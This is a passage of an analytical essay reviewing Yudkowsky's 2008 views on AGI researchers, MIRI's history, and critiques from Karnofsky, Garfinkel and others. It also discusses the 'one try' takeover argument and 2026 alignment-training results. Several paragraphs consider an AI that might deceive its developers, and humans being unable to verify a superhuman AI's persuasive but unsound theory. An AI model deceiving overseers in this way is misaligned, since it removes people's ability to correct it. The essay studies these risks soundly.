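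A commenter called Yvain argued that if Yudkowsky's unfinished theory already made his AI safer than a careless rival's, he should keep researching only for as long as he could still win the race. Since Yudkowsky planned to continue until he was satisfied, Yvain concluded that he must have a very low opinion of the competition. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. Judging by his own past, he thought that anyone able enough to get close to AGI would see the danger and stop, because there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be" while still charging ahead. He admitted that this was the last remaining hope. A later reader replied that able people might accept more risk to others, or work for institutions that pushed them to.

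### What happened afterwards

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky writes that he didn't panic when yet another project promised general intelligence in five years. He was right not to. A commenter named one company making such a promise, A2I2, and neither it nor anyone else had an AGI by 2013. But this was an easy prediction, which a sceptic who had never met an AGI researcher would also have made.

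Yudkowsky's caution about the longer run was more impressive. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, was the kind of breakthrough he had said might bring in scientists of Norvig's calibre. Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. In June 2026, Legg and 13 co-authors at Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what comes after AGI. The paper describes human-level AI as having been "far-fetched speculation" a decade earlier.

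The hope that able people would stop did not come true. In May 2023, Legg, Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They understood the danger well enough to sign, but they kept building AI. Yudkowsky had treated recklessness as a failure of intelligence. A later reader's explanation that it can also come from values and institutions fits these people better.

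Yudkowsky was partly right about the mob. Deep learning advanced through shared tricks that worked before anyone could explain them. But much of the progress came from large companies with enormous computing power, and the small AGI community he described played a lesser part. A commenter who expected AGI to arrive through steady improvements to products like Google's search engine, without any "precise theory", came closer to what happened.

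MIRI never produced the theory. In December 2020 it said that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed, and in January 2024 its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI more intelligent than people. Legg had been right that a cautious group wouldn't be first. MIRI's failure is weaker evidence of who was right about the problem itself, because Yudkowsky would expect it if the problem was as hard as he said, and Legg would expect it from anyone working without a concrete design.

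### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can experiment on an AI while it is too weak to resist them, but their methods must still work once it is strong enough to kill everyone, and they will get only one attempt. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently able and careful researcher might succeed. He and Soares now think that nobody can with anything like present methods. According to Lawfare's review of the book, they want to suspend all efforts to make machines think.

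Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the sharp line between the time before AI can take over the world and the time after. Writing for their AI company, Mechanize, they point out that there are many degrees of power between a helpless system and one that can take over. Microsoft is in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't easily conquer anyone. They argue that AIs will pass through the same middle range, and that their makers will be able to notice problems and fix them. OpenAI's models, they say, became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

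Barnett and colleagues also attack the comparison with evolution, which the mob argument relied on. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which hold very little of the information that ends up in its brain. Developers train a neural network by adjusting all its internal numbers directly, so they should have much finer control over what it learns.

Yudkowsky (2026) gave his fullest reply to the case for gradual correction in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He describes Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that could receive software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. NASA never regained contact, because the update had broken the radio link needed to fix it. He adds that events can unfold gradually and still be too fast, as in 1940, when German troops crossed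 into France one battalion after another and the French still did not have time to rebuild their defences.

These examples show that practice and a plan for repairs can fail, but not how often. Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and the lander had worked for six years before the bad update. Yudkowsky grants that serious engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. But he thinks AI companies have nothing like NASA's caution or its knowledge of the physics, so in his view competence still matters but must meet a higher standard. He and his critics agree that developers can learn from weaker systems, but disagree about whether the lessons will be enough for stronger ones.

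### Evidence from 2026

Developers now train a model on a vast amount of text, then add most of its good behaviour through further training, which is roughly what Yudkowsky told Legg nobody could do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested ways of doing this further training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on cases like those fictional dilemmas also improved its behaviour in them, but made no difference in separate audits.

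Trial and error succeeded here, because the researchers compared methods and found one that carried over to different situations, without needing a theory of stable self-improvement. But their less successful method is a warning for Barnett and colleagues, since fine control over a network's numbers produced good behaviour only where the researchers had trained for it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a problem for anyone relying on lessons from weak systems, because moving to a system that nobody can correct is a very large change of context. None of this work tested such a system, so it can't settle whether developers would get only one try.

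AI also does a growing share of the research, so human ability may no longer limit progress. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky mocks the hope of relying on AI for this. He imagines a French general who wants to kidnap a German infant and ask him how to beat Germany once he is old enough to predict what the Germans will do but too young to have thought of lying. The analogy works only if an AI able to solve the problem would also be able and willing to deceive, which may not be true of every useful assistant.

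A more basic difficulty follows from Yudkowsky's own rule that people can't tell apart levels of ability far above their own. If an AI proposes a theory of Friendliness that no human could have found, its readers may not be able to tell whether the theory is sound or just persuasive. A computer can check a proof for them, but only if someone has first stated exactly what the proof should show. When readers asked Yudkowsky in 2008 what a Friendly AI would do, he referred them to an older essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which says roughly that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. No one has yet turned that into a statement a computer could check.

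## Is the stance elitist or self-serving?

Critics of Yudkowsky's view of other researchers have complained that he despises ordinary people, that he was promoting himself and his institute, and that he trusts his own judgement so much that he is dangerous. These complaints need separate answers, because someone can look down on everybody and gain nothing by it, or care sincerely about humanity and still be far too sure of himself.

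### Contempt for ordinary people

Dale Carrico, who taught at the San Francisco Art Institute, made the harshest attack in a blog post on January 1, 2016, titled *Robot Cultist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Ugly Celebration of Plutocracy*. Carrico (2016) goes through long passages of *Competent Elites* and answers them one by one. He objects most to the claim that rich executives seem "more alive", which he thinks dismisses the lives and intelligence of everyone else and leads eventually to genocidal politics. He also offers more ordinary explanations for what Yudkowsky saw. Executives may talk fast because they are used to selling things, and they may take up each other's suggestions because they are networking or already agreed. And readers have only Yudkowsky's word that the topics were deep.

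The duller explanations are good ones. They resemble Hanson's objection, and Yudkowsky had already admitted that his sample was biased. But they show only that he may have overrated the executives. Much of the rest of Carrico's criticism is abuse, or guesswork about how much Yudkowsky enjoyed writing the essay. Carrico also finds it hard to believe the ending, where Yudkowsky calls this a "hideously unfair world" that he hopes to fix. But people can consistently think that ability and happiness are very unequally shared and be sorry about it, and Yudkowsky imagined that future technology might close the gap.

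*Above-Average AI Scientists* is kinder in its claims than in its tone. Yudkowsky grants in the title that the researchers were better than average. He writes that they are "not evil", mean no harm and aren't dangerous as individuals, and his reply to the "sorting-hat" complaint left open that they might contribute. But the people he was describing had reason to feel insulted. He calls some of them "AGI wannabes" and others "completely hopeless ordinary programmers", and predicts that they will take offence if anyone suggests they need to be "a little less imperfect".

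One commenter, James Miller, treated the complaint as a factual question. He thought most innovation came from gradual improvements, and that for this kind of work 50 people barely able to earn a Master's degree in chemistry were worth far more than one person with Yudkowsky's IQ. Carl Shulman replied that even if four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would beat six geniuses, it wouldn't follow that 2,000 passable programmers would beat the four geniuses and their assistants. Miller pointed out that passable people contributed in both cases, so the chemist could be useful after all, though Yudkowsky had told him he didn't have a hope. Miller seems right about that, at least once there is a theory for assistants to work on, which there wasn't in 2008.

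### Standing and money

The Singularity Institute depended on donations, and donors had little reason to support it if a better-funded researcher was going to build AGI first whatever it did. Yudkowsky argued in the post that such researchers were less formidable than they looked, so he had an interest in its conclusion. In 2008, one reader asked whether the post's tone had anything to do with raising funds for the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference.

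A motive like this can't refute an argument. Whether a powerful AI with the wrong goals would leave nobody alive to correct it doesn't depend on who benefits from saying so, and readers can examine the reasons for themselves. But the ranking of researchers rests on impressions that only Yudkowsky had, so readers have to take his word for it, and it matters what he stands to gain.

Bayes' rule shows how much a judge's self-interest can matter. Suppose a disinterested judge would call the field ordinary 80 per cent of the time if it was, and 20 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Hearing this verdict should move someone from even odds to 80 per cent confidence. Suppose instead that a judge with something to gain would call it ordinary 90 per cent of the time if it was, and 60 per cent if it wasn't. The same verdict should then move the listener only to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented,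 but they illustrate how an interested judge can be sincere and still provide much weaker evidence.

The rule also applies to Yudkowsky's opponents. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company that would suffer if governments halted AI work. When their essay was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader defended Yudkowsky by saying he had long ago anticipated critics who accept only one kind of evidence. That was the right sort of reply because it addressed their reasoning without bringing up their business.

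The institute knew it had a reputation for arrogance. In January 2012 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published a post asking for the worst examples, *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (2012). He had just published an article about rationality using examples from his own life, and some people had taken it as boasting. He quoted a friend who said that academic mathematicians have a taboo against advertising their own talent, and that Yudkowsky's manner and lack of technical publications made him hard to take seriously. This was partly why the friend had not donated until meeting someone from the institute in person.

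If Yudkowsky adopted the tone to raise money, it put off at least one donor. Another commenter thought the institute differed in several ways from a group that had invented all this as a cover for fundraising. A third said that frauds would have been better at public relations. On the other side, a commenter had heard that giving to the institute was the best donation anyone could make, and called this claim "extremely self serving", even if it was true. The claim also required donors to accept several uncertain ideas at once, including that Friendly AI was possible and that more money would noticeably improve the institute's research. One reader remembered hearing the claim too but couldn't find where the institute had made it.

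A commenter called XiXiDu answered Muehlhauser's request with passages from *Competent Elites* and *Above-Average AI Scientists*. Muehlhauser replied that they sounded arrogant to him, but asked, "do you think any of the claims in these paragraphs is false?" XiXiDu thought this beside the point, because an organisation that needs money and mathematicians has to care how it sounds. Another commenter did answer the question. He took the passages to mean that Yudkowsky understood AI much better than nearly everyone in a large field, which he considered unlikely from the start, and he would want to see great achievements before believing it.

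Yudkowsky joined in and challenged his critics to find anywhere he had called himself a mathematical genius. He suspected that people with an instinctive alarm for anyone "trying to accomplish goals beyond your social status" had made up much of the supposed arrogance. He may have been right about some of them, but pointing to critics' motives doesn't answer their criticism, any more than pointing to his motives would answer his arguments. Nor does it answer the commenter who simply asked for evidence of achievement.

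### What the charity evaluator found

Holden Karnofsky made the same request at much greater length. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities, and people kept asking him to evaluate the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), he explained why he wouldn't recommend it. One reason was that its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, without good evidence. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he thought they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as sensible essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their writer could play.

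Karnofsky wanted to see successful businesses, major awards, clear innovations or other results that outsiders could recognise. He worried that a group without such results could dismiss people who rejected its arguments as less rational, and never improve the arguments. It might also hire only people who already agreed with it. He also found ordinary failings, such as the institute's loss of $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget for the year.

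In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser says that rationality predicts success only weakly, so a lack of impressive achievements doesn't prove a lack of rationality. He considers the institute's people more rational than most, but concedes that they had "often overestimated their own rationality, myself included", and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. The institute had won judgments against the two former employees who took the money, and it had tightened its financial controls.

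His account of how he repaired the institute is hard to reconcile with the institute's opinion of itself. In the comments to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he says that he had no management experience, and that he solved almost every problem by reading the experts, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. Running a small charity is far easier than building a Friendly AI, so ordinary competence can be enough for the charity and not for the AI, but the institute had lacked ordinary competence for years.

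Karnofsky was right about the institute's habits, but much of what he predicted about AI has turned out to be wrong. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless, and AI companies now spend a great deal of effort on shaping their models' goals. He expected AGI to work like Google Maps, which calculates routes and displays them but doesn't drive the car. Muehlhauser answered that even if six teams built only such tools, the seventh might build an AI that acted on its own, because that would be more powerful. Companies have since built many AIs that act on their own. Karnofsky later took the risks seriously and wrote about why he had been dismissive.

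### Overconfidence

Yudkowsky thought AI scientists were dangerous because they weren't smart enough to make a safe AI. A commenter on *Above-Average AI Scientists* thought Yudkowsky himself was dangerous because he believed he was smart enough to make one. Someone replied that Yudkowsky wouldn't build anything until he had a formal proof of its safety. Phil Goetz, another commenter, wasn't reassured, because he thought Yudkowsky was more likely to mistakenly convince himself that he had a proof than to have one.

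Goetz granted that Yudkowsky might have a better chance than anyone else of building a good AI. He was worried about the cases where Yudkowsky was wrong, because he expected him to go ahead anyway and ignore people who pointed out the mistake. It would take only a few such cases to cancel out the advantage. Goetz therefore proposed scoring a would-be builder like this:

score = intelligence × precision ÷ self-estimated precision

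"Precision", a term from machine learning, is the share of someone's answers that are good, ignoring the questions they fail to answer. A commenter called Nick objected that the formula penalises people who think they are precise, even when they are right. He suggested dividing intelligence by 1 plus the gap between real and self-estimated precision. The table compares the two formulas for three invented researchers.

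| Researcher | Intelligence | Precision | Self-estimate | Goetz's score | Nick's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 150 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 100 | 115 |
| Accurate | 120 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 120 | 120 |
| Modest | 120 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 144 | 109 |

Goetz's formula ranks the brilliant but overconfident researcher last, as he intended. It also ranks the modest researcher well ahead of the accurate one, who is right far more often and knows it. Nick's formula corrects this but ranks the overconfident researcher above the modest one. Under either formula, anyone who judges themselves correctly gets a score equal to their intelligence, however often they are wrong.

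Goetz agreed that the objection was a real problem. He kept his version because he thought it was worse to overestimate your precision than to underestimate it by the same amount, and said he only meant to illustrate that overconfidence was "a serious character flaw in a potential god". Yudkowsky's own premises support him. If one mistake kills everybody, a builder who wrongly goes ahead does much more harm than one who wrongly holds back.

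Karnofsky shared Goetz's doubts about proof. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who said that cryptographers regularly prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof, or the definition of security it used, was wrong. Karnofsky thought that switching on an AI would carry an over 90 per cent chance of disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was Friendly. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but replied that not trying would almost certainly be worse.

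The institute never produced the theory, and Yudkowsky never claimed to have a proof. This is only weak evidence against Goetz's prediction that he would fool himself, because he never got close enough to a proof to be tempted to claim one.

Yudkowsky ranked himself below Jaynes and perhaps below Conway. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* he admits that comparing himself with other AGI researchers when he was young had left him "way too impressed with myself", and says he should have compared himself with Norvig or reached up toward Jaynes. These remarks are a decent answer to anyone who thinks he considered himself the cleverest person alive. They don't answer Goetz, because people can be modest about their talent and still be much too sure of a particular conclusion. They also don't make his ranking of other people more accurate.

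### His forecasting record

Yudkowsky's predictions are the better test of overconfidence. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected some that failed in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky began saying that humanity was almost certain to die from AI. Garfinkel argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to any other intelligent person who has thought about it for a long time. He says that he picked bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better.

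Two of Yudkowsky's early forecasts were plainly wrong. In 1999 he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse it, probably causing human extinction. In 2001 his institute expected its AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was about 20 when he made the first forecast, that the institute called the second only a guess that depended on funding, and that he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel wasn't persuaded that youth excused the nanotechnology forecast, because few people that age help to found an organisation in the belief that a new technology will kill everyone within about a decade. He also thought the forecast closely resembled what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI.

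A third example comes from Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson, which began in 2008. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world. He was wrong that a basement would be enough, since progress has taken enormous amounts of data and computing power. It is still an open question whether AI will eventually improve itself very suddenly. Hanson also made a mistake in the debate when he praised CYC, a project that now looks like a dead end.

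The basement team also fits badly with *Above-Average AI Scientists*. Yudkowsky described it as "a lot like the sort of wannabe AI programming teams you see nowadays", yet he says in the post that only the whole community of such people is dangerous. He could answer that the team would draw on everyone else's published insights. Even so, he worried much less about individual projects when ranking researchers than when imagining how AGI would arrive.

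Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky has never properly acknowledged this record. Yudkowsky admits many mistakes in his autobiographical posts, but they are mostly about how long he took to see that AI was dangerous. The posts don't address whether he tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought the post drew the wrong lesson. He argued that people who open up a new subject have to make large claims, and that for them "a mixed track record is the price of entry". More cautious researchers, he said, have cleaner records partly because they never predicted anything so bold. Ngo would scale down Yudkowsky's confidence but still give his general picture a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from being good at estimating probabilities.

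Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave an example of why the probabilities matter to someone choosing between work on AI risk and work on pandemics. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50 per cent, it makes a difference in half of them. Other commenters doubted that Yudkowsky's real estimate was so extreme and guessed about 95 per cent. Even then, preventing the pandemic would make a lasting difference in only one future in 20.

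Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it, because the post did little to weigh Yudkowsky's failures against his early insights. He also regretted not explaining that his examples were the ones that came to mind after he had read old documents some years before. He was no longer sure that the example about an argument from the mathematics of rational choice belonged on the list, but he still thought the record showed a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

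Ngo's defence works better for the argument of the 2008 posts than for the ranking of researchers. Yudkowsky was early to see that a field might need higher standards than science usually demands. Others could take up that idea and test it themselves, but accepting his ranking meant trusting his estimates of people, and even Ngo wouldn't have taken his confidence at face value.
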